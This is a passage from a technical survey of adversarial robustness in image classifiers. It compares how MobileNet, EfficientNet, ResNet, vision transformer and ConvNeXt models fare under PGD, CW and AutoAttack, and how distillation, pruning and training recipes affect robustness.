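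The claim holds better within one family, where size seems to matter. The same team trained four residual networks with the same recipe and budget. ResNet-18 lost 16.67 points, ResNet-50 lost 12.97, a ResNet-50 with twice the width lost 10.07, and one with four times the width lost 8.24. Size predicts the loss poorly across different designs. MobileNet-v2, for example, lost less than ResNet-18, which has more than three times as many weights.

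The table has no robust accuracy figures, so the losses in clean accuracy are hard to interpret. A small loss might mean that the training worked well or that it added little robustness, since a network that gained none could have kept all its clean accuracy.

The team also did not tune the training recipe to each network. The settings are typical of those for ResNets, and they seem to suit the phone networks badly even without an attack. The designers of MobileNet-v2 reported an ImageNet accuracy of 72.0%, almost seven points more than the ordinarily trained version here. Some of the apparent disadvantage of small networks may therefore come from an unsuitable recipe.

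### MobileNet under two attacks

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) report robust accuracy for four networks in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD at 8/255 and tested them with several attacks, including 20-step PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
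| ResNet-20 | 76.67% | 43.12% | 39.78% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 82.97% | 44.42% | 30.24% |
| EfficientNet | 76.10% | 45.41% | 46.39% |
| WRN-34-10 | 85.85% | 44.45% | 26.58% |

The four networks are within 2.3 points of each other under PGD, and MobileNet-V2 matches a WideResNet with about twenty times as many weights. The gap between first and last grows to almost 20 points under CW. EfficientNet stays first, but the WideResNet drops from second to last, and MobileNet-V2 scores 14 points lower than it did under PGD.

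Two attacks can give such different results because they try to increase different quantities. PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient pushes up the scores of all the wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities. CW looks at the margin:

```
margin = max z(i) − z(y),   i ≠ y
```

Here z(i) is the logit of class i and y is the correct class. The image is misclassified when the margin is positive, so CW targets the wrong class with the highest logit. An image of a cat may be classified correctly under PGD, which pushes towards all nine wrong classes, but misclassified under an attack that pushes only towards "dog". The lowest accuracy under any valid attack is the best available upper bound on robust accuracy, which would be 30.24% for MobileNet-V2.

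There are reasons to doubt that figure. Huang, Tao and colleagues give a budget of 8/255 for their attacks but do not say which version of CW they used, and the original version has no fixed budget because it searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Their CW results are also odd. Filtering the finest detail out of the attacked images raised ResNet-20's accuracy from 39.78% to 61.06% under CW, but by less than a point under PGD. This suggests that the CW images had only just crossed into the wrong class.

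The gap is much smaller with a version of CW that stays within the perturbation budget. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training. Its accuracy was 50.10% under 20-step PGD, 49.33% under the bounded CW attack and 46.32% under AutoAttack. PGD alone therefore overstated the model's robustness by about four points, which is enough to change a ranking but far less than fourteen points.

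The PGD column doesn't establish a ranking either. Huang, Tao and colleagues attribute the other three networks' advantage over ResNet-20 to their larger capacity, but the WideResNet has by far the most capacity and does no better than MobileNet-V2. In another experiment they changed only the batch size for ResNet-20, and its accuracy under PGD ranged from 41.71% to 44.31%, a wider range than the one between the four architectures.

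### Smooth adversarial training

The best-known robust EfficientNets on ImageNet come from a study of the activation function. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. ReLU therefore passes no gradient for an input of −0.01 but the full gradient for a nearly identical input of 0.01.

This matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the program uses gradients both to attack the image and to update the weights. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an attack step is larger, and many inputs to the activation function may cross zero along the way. The gradient at the start then predicts the effect of the step poorly. A smooth replacement for ReLU is the parametric softplus:

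```
f(x)  = (1/α) · log( 1 + exp(αx) )
f′(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−αx) )
```

The constant α sets how closely the curve follows ReLU. Xie and colleagues chose α = 10, which makes the slope change gradually around zero, from 0.475 at −0.01 to 0.525 at 0.01.

To isolate the effect of the gradient, they kept ReLU in the forward pass of a ResNet-50 and used the softplus slope only in the backward pass, so the network's output for any given weights stayed the same. They trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255 and tested with 200-step PGD at the same budget. The last two rows of the table show networks that use a smooth function in both passes.

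| Activation in ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

The smoother weight update helped more than the smoother attack gradient. Using more computation to train the ReLU network did not have the same effect. A second attack step in training added only 0.6 points of robustness, and doubling the length of training lowered it by 1.8 points.

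SiLU and softplus also differ from ReLU by giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. SmoothReLU has no kink but, like ReLU, is zero for all negative inputs, and it still gained 7.3 points. Another test used ELU, which is smooth only when its parameter equals 1. Raising the parameter to 2 introduced a kink and lowered the score by 7.9 points, while a version of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost only 0.5 points.

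These are strong controlled comparisons, but smoothness cannot fully explain the results. Softplus in both passes reached 38.7%, 3.6 points less than SiLU, although both are smooth. The effect also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points, but SiLU lowered it. Gowal and colleagues used a WideResNet and more attack steps, and found that SiLU helped and softplus did not. SiLU does seem to help consistently on ImageNet, but the gain Peng and colleagues measured on their redesigned ResNet-50 was 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.3 points here.

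### Robust EfficientNets

EfficientNet's original design already uses SiLU, so smooth adversarial training requires no change to the architecture. Xie and colleagues first trained EfficientNets with the same recipe as their ResNets:

| Network, all with SiLU | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 65.1% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| ResNeXt-152, wider, with 380-pixel images | 78.2% | 51.2% |
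| EfficientNet-B7 | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| EfficientNet-L1 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| EfficientNet-L1, with its own recipe | 82.2% | 58.6% |

EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million weights, about a fifth as many as ResNet-50. It is 4.6 points more robust than the standard ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, but 4.7 points less robust than a ResNet-50 with SiLU. Its advantage over the standard ResNet-50 is due to the activation function rather than a more robust architecture.

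Larger EfficientNets increase depth, width and image resolution together. Xie and colleagues increased each separately in a ResNet-50 and found that each improved robustness. They were surprised that higher resolution helped, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixel values to change. Raising the resolution from 224 to 380 pixels added 1.8 points of robust accuracy.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a recipe closer to the one that EfficientNet's designers recommend, with weaker weight decay, more regularisation, weight averaging and twice as many epochs. It raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.6 points. With this recipe, EfficientNet-L1 reached a clean accuracy of 84.1% under ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered that by 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 points for ResNet-50 with SiLU. This fits the pattern that large networks lose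 less clean accuracy, although the two networks differ in design and recipe as well as size.

None of these ImageNet figures comes from AutoAttack. Xie and colleagues checked that PGD had converged. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 with SiLU fell from 48.7% with 5 PGD steps to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200. More steps would probably change little, but an attack with a different loss could fool the model on more images. The 58.6% for EfficientNet-L1 is therefore not comparable with AutoAttack scores for other ImageNet models.

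### AdvProp has a different purpose

Some public EfficientNet checkpoints were trained with adversarial images but are not robust models in the usual sense. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposed the training method, AdvProp, to raise accuracy on unmodified images.

Training only on attacked images normally lowers accuracy on unmodified images. For EfficientNet-B3, it fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Xie and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using the average and spread of the current batch, was partly responsible. Attacked and unmodified images have different statistics, so a layer that handles both has to use a compromise between the two.

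AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one main and one auxiliary, and shares all other weights. Each training step attacks a batch using the auxiliary set, then computes the loss on the unmodified batch through the main set and on the attacked batch through the auxiliary set. It updates the weights to lower the sum of the two losses. After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers.

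The method raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. It also helped on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. For networks smaller than B4, clean accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, and B0 did best with the weakest attack, a single step at 1/255. Xie and colleagues think small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples, even with separate normalisation.

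The AdvProp paper does not report accuracy under a norm-bounded attack, and the released networks lack the normalisation layers fitted to attacked images during training, so an AdvProp label is not evidence of adversarial robustness. EfficientNet-B7 reaches 85.2% clean accuracy with AdvProp, which aims to improve clean accuracy, and 79.8% with smooth adversarial training, which aims for robustness. AdvProp also adds a lot of computation to training, which *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tries to reduce by generating the adversarial examples more efficiently.

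### Distillation from a robust teacher

A small network can also learn from a large one that is already robust. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained teacher. These probabilities contain more information than a label. For a picture of a cat, the label is "cat", but the teacher might give 70% to cat, 20% to dog and the rest to other classes.

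Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2 as the student. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million weights, 5% as many as their largest teacher, a WRN-34-10, and uses 1.4% as much computation to classify an image.

The first experiments used ordinary distillation, where the student sees only unmodified images. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% accuracy under 20-step PGD produced a student with 38.21%. A more robust teacher, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, had 56.61%, but its student had only 21.69%. With a WRN-34-10 from plain adversarial training as the teacher, the student reached 92.49% clean accuracy, above its teacher's 84.41%, but only 5.46% under attack.

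Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) adds an attack on the student. PGD finds a changed image x′ that increases the student's loss, and the student then learns to give the same answer for x′ as the teacher gives for the unmodified image x. Zi and colleagues later replaced the remaining uses of the true label with the teacher's probabilities, in a method called RSLAD:

```
ARD:    L = α · t² · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · CE( S(x), y )
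RSLAD:  L = α · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) )
```

S and T are the outputs of the student and the teacher, and α balances the two terms. ARD divides the logits by the temperature t, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The attack in RSLAD also searches for the image that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's, whereas the attack in ARD moves it away from the true label.

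With the TRADES-trained WRN-34-10 as its teacher, ARD gave MobileNetV2 50.42% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training without a teacher. The training time was practically the same, at about 41 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the teacher's own training. Goldblum and colleagues tried several other attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps, and the advantage remained. They did not use AutoAttack, but Zi and colleagues did, on both MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18:

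| Training method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.48% | 46.32% | 83.38% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 80.57% | 47.17% | 81.93% | 49.23% |
| ARD | 83.20% | 48.34% | 83.93% | 49.19% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 50.17% | 83.38% | 51.49% |

The distilled MobileNetV2 is 2.9 points less robust than its WRN-34-10 teacher, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.08%. The other student, ResNet-18, has almost five times as many weights as MobileNetV2. It is slightly less robust than MobileNetV2 after plain adversarial training but two points more robust after TRADES, so which architecture looks more robust depends on the training method. The training method also has a larger effect than the architecture. Switching from plain adversarial training to RSLAD adds 3.9 points for MobileNetV2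 and 5.7 for ResNet-18.

About half a point of RSLAD's 2.3-point advantage over ARD comes from longer training. RSLAD ran for 300 epochs and ARD for 200, and when Zi and colleagues extended ARD to 300, its ResNet-18 student rose from 49.19% to 49.70%. The robustness of the teacher matters far more. With soft labels from an ordinarily trained teacher, RSLAD gave ResNet-18 only 42.87%, less than adversarial training with plain labels.

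A teacher can also be too large. The ResNet-18 student did best with the WRN-34-10 teacher and worse with larger ones, including a WRN-70-16. Zi and colleagues suggest that a very complex teacher's outputs are too hard for a small student to imitate.

More recent work has tried to make distillation practical for many kinds of device. Phones and cameras differ in memory and speed, and the earlier methods need a new training run for every student. *ProARD* (2025) trains one adjustable network that contains many possible students, then searches among them for a good balance of accuracy and robustness. Its experiments use ResNet and MobileNet designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *CIARD* (2025) uses a cyclic, iterative procedure for robust distillation. Other work tries to detect attacked images. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026)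 examines this approach for networks that use depthwise-separable convolutions, as MobileNet does.

### Pruning and low-precision weights

Pruning starts with a large robust network and removes most of its weights, usually those closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the adversarial training loss to select which weights to remove. It gives every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, attacks the images, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. After 20 epochs, it permanently removes the low-scoring weights and trains the rest for another 100 epochs.

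The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, for a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Weights removed | Smallest weights first | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% / 57.2% | 85.6% / 57.2% |
| 90% | 82.8% / 53.8% | 83.7% / 55.2% |
| 95% | 79.3% / 48.8% | 82.7% / 54.2% |
| 99% | 66.6% / 36.1% | 75.6% / 47.3% |

Removing 90% of a network's weights lowers its robustness by only two points. Starting with a large network seems important. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a VGG16 with 99% of its connections missing from the start, it reached 24.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.7% when they pruned the full network to the same size.

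MobileNet-v2 has far fewer weights to prune than ResNet-18. After HYDRA pruned 99% of the weights, MobileNet-v2 had 39.7% clean and 26.4% robust accuracy, while ResNet-18 had 69.0% and 41.6%. An earlier pruning method reduced MobileNet-v2 to 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The comparison with ResNet-18 does not show that MobileNet-v2 uses its remaining weights less well, because it has only about 23,000 left and ResNet-18 has about 112,000.

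Pruning is harder on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 32.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to 21.4% after losing 95% of its weights and to 13.0% after losing 99%. HYDRA removes scattered individual connections, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that pruning leaves a network's depth unchanged and may not make it faster. Removing whole filters would reduce computation more directly, but even with HYDRA, removing half the filters of a VGG16 cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 38.0%.

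Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can be combined with pruning. Sehwag and colleagues reduced their pruned networks to 8 bits and lost less than half a point of clean or robust accuracy. Using even fewer bits reduces robustness more unless the network is specially trained. In experiments by Huang, Tao and colleagues, ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD fell from 43.12% to 38.75% with 4-bit weights and 32.68% with 2-bit weights. Adding a module that smooths the convolution filters during training recovered most of this loss, raising accuracy to 42.47% at 4 bits and 40.45% at 2 bits.

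## Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

Early attempts to make vision transformers robust went badly. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained an XCiT-S on ImageNet at 4/255 with the usual transformer recipe, and it reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 of about the same size, with GELU in place of ReLU, reached 35.51%. With ordinary training, the XCiT-S is the more accurate model, at 82.0% clean accuracy compared with 76.0% for the ResNet-50.

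A convolutional network has built-in, useful assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A transformer has to learn both from data. In ordinary training, a very large dataset or heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) makes up for the lack of built-in assumptions. Adversarial training is harder, and settings that hardly matter for a ResNet can determine whether a transformer learns at all.

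Ordinarily trained transformers resist extremely small changes better than convolutional networks do, but the advantage disappears at the usual budgets. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* that the results that had raised hopes for transformers used budgets such as ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step.

### Initial weights, clipping and the optimiser

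Mo and colleagues tested the basic training settings one at a time on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, which contains full-size photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained a ViT-B and a Swin-B for 40 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255. For CIFAR-10 they used patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which divide each image into 64 pieces, because 16 × 16 patches would give only four.

With random initial weights, the ViT-B correctly classified only about 30% of the attacked training images, so it failed to fit even its training data. Starting from weights produced by ordinary training on ImageNet raised robust accuracy on the test images by around 16 points. These weights give adversarial training a workable starting point, although they are not robust themselves. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, gave slightly lower robustness than pretraining on the standard ImageNet set of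 1.2 million.

Gradient clipping mattered just as much. Before each weight update, it scales any gradient longer than 1 down to length 1 without changing its direction. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. DeiT-S is a small ViT from a project on training transformers without very large datasets.

| Network | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.33% | 10.00% |
| DeiT-S | 47.26% | 10.00% |
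| Swin-B | 45.28% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.19% | 49.02% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10%. Mo and colleagues found that, without gradient clipping, the networks' gradients exploded at the start of training. Anyone who trained a ViT with a ResNet recipe that lacked clipping might have concluded that the architecture was unsuitable.

The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. Transformers normally train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. ViT-B reached 49.06% with plain stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate that drops in stages, compared with 46.16% with AdamW and a cyclic schedule, its best on Imagenette. Doubling training to 80 epochs did not help.

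With these settings, Mo and colleagues compared Swin transformers with convolutional networks under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Swin-Ti | WRN-50-2 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.02% | 43.98% | 51.33% | 44.88% |
| Imagenette | 61.00% | 71.80% | 62.00% | 73.80% |

The convolutional networks score five to six points higher than the transformers on CIFAR-10 but more than ten points lower on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues attribute this to image resolution, since Swin was designed for large images with objects at several scales. The initial weights may also explain the reversal. They come from training on ImageNet, which includes Imagenette's ten classes, so a network that is better at ImageNet starts with an advantage on Imagenette. The training recipes also differ, since only the transformers were trained with blended and pasted images.

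### Easier attacks in the first epochs

Mo and colleagues also made the attack weaker at the start of training, in two ways that use the structure of a transformer. Each block adds the output of its attention layer to the block's input, so the gradient can flow back through the attention layer or around it. Attention random dropping blocks the path through the attention layer with probability p while the program computes the attack. Perturbation random masking removes the perturbation from a random share k of the patches before each attack step. Both values fall linearly to zero:

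```
p = k = 1 − n / n_w     for epochs n ≤ n_w
```

For example, with a warm-up of n_w = 10 epochs, the attack at epoch 5 leaves half the patches unperturbed and ignores about half the attention layers. It runs at full strength from epoch 10.

| Network and dataset | AutoAttack accuracy without warm-up | With both methods |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 49.06% | 50.03% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 46.89% | 47.50% |
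| ConViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 34.21% | 49.33% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 28.81% | 34.62% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 37.91% | 38.61% |

Most of the gains on CIFAR-10 are around one point, and Mo and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each network and method, which slightly favours the new methods. The gain was large for ConViT-B, a ViT whose attention layers can start out behaving like convolutions, because ordinary adversarial training had largely failed on it and the warm-up made the start of training easier. Without the warm-up, its clean accuracy was only 61.54%.

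The ImageNet runs lasted only ten epochs. The Swin-B reached 38.61%, slightly above the best ImageNet entry on *RobustBench* at the time, a WideResNet-50-2 with 38.14%. Without the warm-up, the Swin-B would have scored slightly below that entry.

### A lighter recipe for ImageNet

Debenedetti and colleagues looked for a training recipe that works on ImageNet without pretrained weights. The usual transformer recipe combines a small weight decay of 0.05 with four heavy augmentations. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle.

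To save computation, they first trained 32 models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with APGD-CE, the first attack in AutoAttack. Most experiments used XCiT-N12, which has 3 million weights. Raising ε gradually from zero over the first 20 epochs, instead of starting with the full budget, increased robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88%. Among the 16 combinations of the four augmentations, using none tied for the highest robust accuracy, 39.22%, while using all four gave 35.38%. Training without them also gave ten points higher accuracy on unmodified images. A weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value, raised the best robust accuracy to 42.02%.

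They then applied the changes cumulatively to XCiT-S12 on the full dataset:

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + ε warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + only cropping, flipping and colour changes | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

The architecture is the same in all four rows, so the recipe accounts for the whole gain of 13 points, and lighter augmentation accounts for most of it. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations already prevent the network from memorising its training images, so heavy augmentation only makes a difficult task harder. They also found that attacks with few steps were more effective during training with the light recipe. The network therefore learned from stronger adversarial examples.

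The light recipe also helped other architectures. DeiT-S rose from 32.70% to 37.90%, and PoolFormer-M12, which replaces attention with simple averaging, rose from 34.08% to 34.72%. ConvNeXt-T failed to learn with the usual recipe, ending at 0.08%, but reached 44.44% with the light one. In ordinary training, the light recipe made all four networks one to two points less accurate, so ordinary training results were a poor guide to which recipe would work best for adversarial training.

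ConvNeXt-T has no attention layers, yet it was 2.7 points more robust than XCiT-S12, with 29 million weights against 26 million. Attention is therefore not necessary to improve on older ResNets. The redesigned ResNet-50 of Peng and colleagues, also purely convolutional, came within 0.3 points of ConvNeXt-T.

Larger XCiTs were more robust, but the largest needed a stronger training attack. XCiT-M12, with 46 million weights, had a robust accuracy of 45.24%. XCiT-L12, with 104 million, had 43.78% when trained with one attack step and 47.60% with two. Ten-step PGD alone would not have revealed the one-step model's lower robustness, because the one-step XCiT-L12 scored 52.22% against it and XCiT-M12 scored 51.50%. APGD-CE reversed the order, with 46.14% for the one-step XCiT-L12 and 47.58% for XCiT-M12.

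Such differences between attacks could indicate gradient masking, but two results give no sign of it. When Debenedetti and colleagues increased the test budget to check for masking, XCiT-S12's accuracy fell smoothly to about zero at 16/255. On the images that survived the two gradient attacks, FAB succeeded once and the gradient-free Square Attack never did.

The same recipe worked for training against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3. XCiT-S12 improved from 29.38% to 39.94%, compared with 35.60% for a ResNet-50 with GELU.

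### Patch stems and convolutional stems

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the training recipe and the stem, a small part of the architecture. A standard ViT has a patch stem, which cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 separate squares of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies the 768 colour values in each square by one learned matrix. In a ViT-S, this gives 384 numbers per square. Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a border are not processed together until the first attention layer.

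A convolutional stem reaches the same output size gradually. It has four 3 × 3 convolutions, each of which moves two pixels at a time and so halves the height and width:

```
size:      224 → 112 → 56 → 28 → 14
channels:    3 →  48 → 96 → 192 → 384
```

A normalisation step and a GELU follow each convolution. The result is again a 14 × 14 grid with 384 numbers at each position, so the transformer blocks need no change. But each position now depends on an area of 31 × 31 pixels, which overlaps its neighbours' areas. In ViT-S, the new stem adds 3.3% to the number of weights and 8.1% to the computation.

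ConvNeXt also has a patch stem, but its patches are only 4 × 4 pixels. Singh and colleagues replaced this stem with two 3 × 3 convolutions, which increased the number of weights in ConvNeXt-T by 0.1% and its computation by 2.9%.

They trained networks with both stems on ImageNet at 4/255, using two attack steps, and measured AutoAttack accuracy after each change to the recipe. The first three rows show results after 50 epochs.

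| Training, cumulative | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, cropping only | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| + pretrained weights | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| + heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

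The changes to training add 11 to 14 points to every network. After those changes, the convolutional stem adds 4.1 points to the ViT and 0.9 to the ConvNeXt, which reduces ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S from 4.6 points to 1.4. ConvNeXt-T also has more weights, 29 million compared with 22 or 23 million for ViT-S.

Pretraining differed slightly between the two stems. No pretrained weights existed for networks with the new stem, so Singh and colleagues combined a random stem with existing weights for the other layers and gave the whole network another 100 epochs of standard training. The networks with patch stems used published weights directly. This difference may have contributed to the ViT's larger gain from the new stem after pretraining. It does not affect the first row, where the new stem added 2.6 points to ViT-S and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T.

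Singh and colleagues also trained Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which lies between the two families. It uses convolutions instead of attention but, like a ViT, cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches and keeps the same resolution throughout. With the full recipe and a patch stem, it reached 44.2%, compared with 44.0% for ViT-S, which is almost the same size. The regular ConvNeXt-T, which starts with small patches and reduces the resolution in stages, reached 48.6%. Its extra weights may explain part of the difference, but how a network reduces the resolution seems to matter more here than whether it uses attention or convolution.

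### Why the recipes disagree

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend light augmentation, whereas Singh and colleagues got their best results with heavy augmentation. Much of the disagreement comes from the initial weights. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation, training failed from random weights, as it had for the earlier team, but succeeded from pretrained weights. They also tested the light recipe's augmentation on pretrained networks with convolutional stems. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T reached 42.2% with cropping only, 45.3% with light augmentation and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. For ViT-S, all three results were within a point of each other, and cropping alone did best.

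A weight decay setting that works well in one training recipe can work badly in another. The value of 0.5 that had worked best for XCiT lowered the pretrained ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5% and the ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2%. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from longer training on small datasets, but on ImageNet, extending training from 50 to 300 epochs added two points to ConvNeXt-T and four to five to ViT-S.

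The studies agree on the effect of pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Singh and colleagues found that starting from weights pretrained on this larger dataset changed robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

A large ViT doesn't need pretrained weights if it gets enough training. For *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B from scratch with two attack steps. Singh and colleagues report that the training lasted 300 epochs with heavy augmentation and that the model reached 53.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. They think the long schedule helped because it allowed the learning rate to rise more gradually at the start.

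Results for a standard ViT-B on ImageNet at 4/255 thus range from 28.81%, which Mo and colleagues obtained after ten epochs without a warm-up, to this 53.50%. The two results differ by almost 25 points, although the architecture is the same.

### Results at several sizes

Singh and colleagues also applied their recipe to larger networks. All the models in the table were trained with two attack steps at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and not on attacks in the other two norms. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

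| Network | Weights (millions) | Epochs | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 300 | 69.22% | 44.04% | 37.52% | 15.12% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23 | 300 | 72.56% | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 300 | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 | 300 | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ViT-M | 39 | 50 | 71.72% | 47.24% | 49.02% | 29.20% |
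| ViT-M, convolutional stem | 40 | 50 | 72.40% | 48.80% | 50.56% | 28.12% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 50 | 74.10% | 52.32% | 43.84% | 19.52% |
| ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 50 | 50 | 74.10% | 52.42% | 50.88% | 25.64% |
| ViT-B | 87 | 50 | 73.32% | 50.02% | 52.14% | 33.12% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87 | 50 | 74.38% | 52.58% | 54.38% | 31.20% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 50 | 75.62% | 54.34% | 48.52% | 23.70% |
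| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 | 50 | 75.32% | 54.38% | 50.06% | 24.76% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87 | 250 | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 | 250 | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |

ConvNeXt has higher ℓ∞ robustness than ViT at every size. For the largest models, the gap after 50 epochs of training is 4.3 points with patch stems and 1.8 with convolutional stems. It shrinks to 1.5 points after 250 epochs. The convolutional stem makes almost no difference to the ℓ∞ robustness of ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B.

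Adding a third attack step during training raised the best ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy to 56.28%, barely above the 56.16% of a Swin-B in the concurrent ARES study. It raised ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem to 50.16%, higher than any network that Debenedetti and colleagues trained, including one with 104 million weights.

The recipe also needs relatively little adversarial training. With the convolutional stem, 50 epochs and one attack step, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.4%, two points more than the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues, using 100 passes through the network per training image instead of 220. These counts exclude the ordinary training that produced the initial weights.

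Larger test images improved robustness further, as larger training images did in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Increasing the test image size from 224 to 256 pixels, without retraining, raised the robustness of ConvNeXt-B with the new stem from 56.1% to 57.3%. A one-point difference between two published scores could therefore come from test image size.

Singh and colleagues took networks that were already robust at 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet, and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. At the larger budget, ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% robust accuracy and ConvNeXt-T 29.6%, compared with 28.7% for an XCiT-L trained at 8/255 from the beginning.

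### Robustness to norms not used in training

The last two columns of the table cover attacks that the networks were not trained against. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker change up to 75 values from 0 to 1, or make small changes to many more. An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows at most four changes from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 limits the change to each value to 4/255, so training against it does not expose a network to large changes in a few values.

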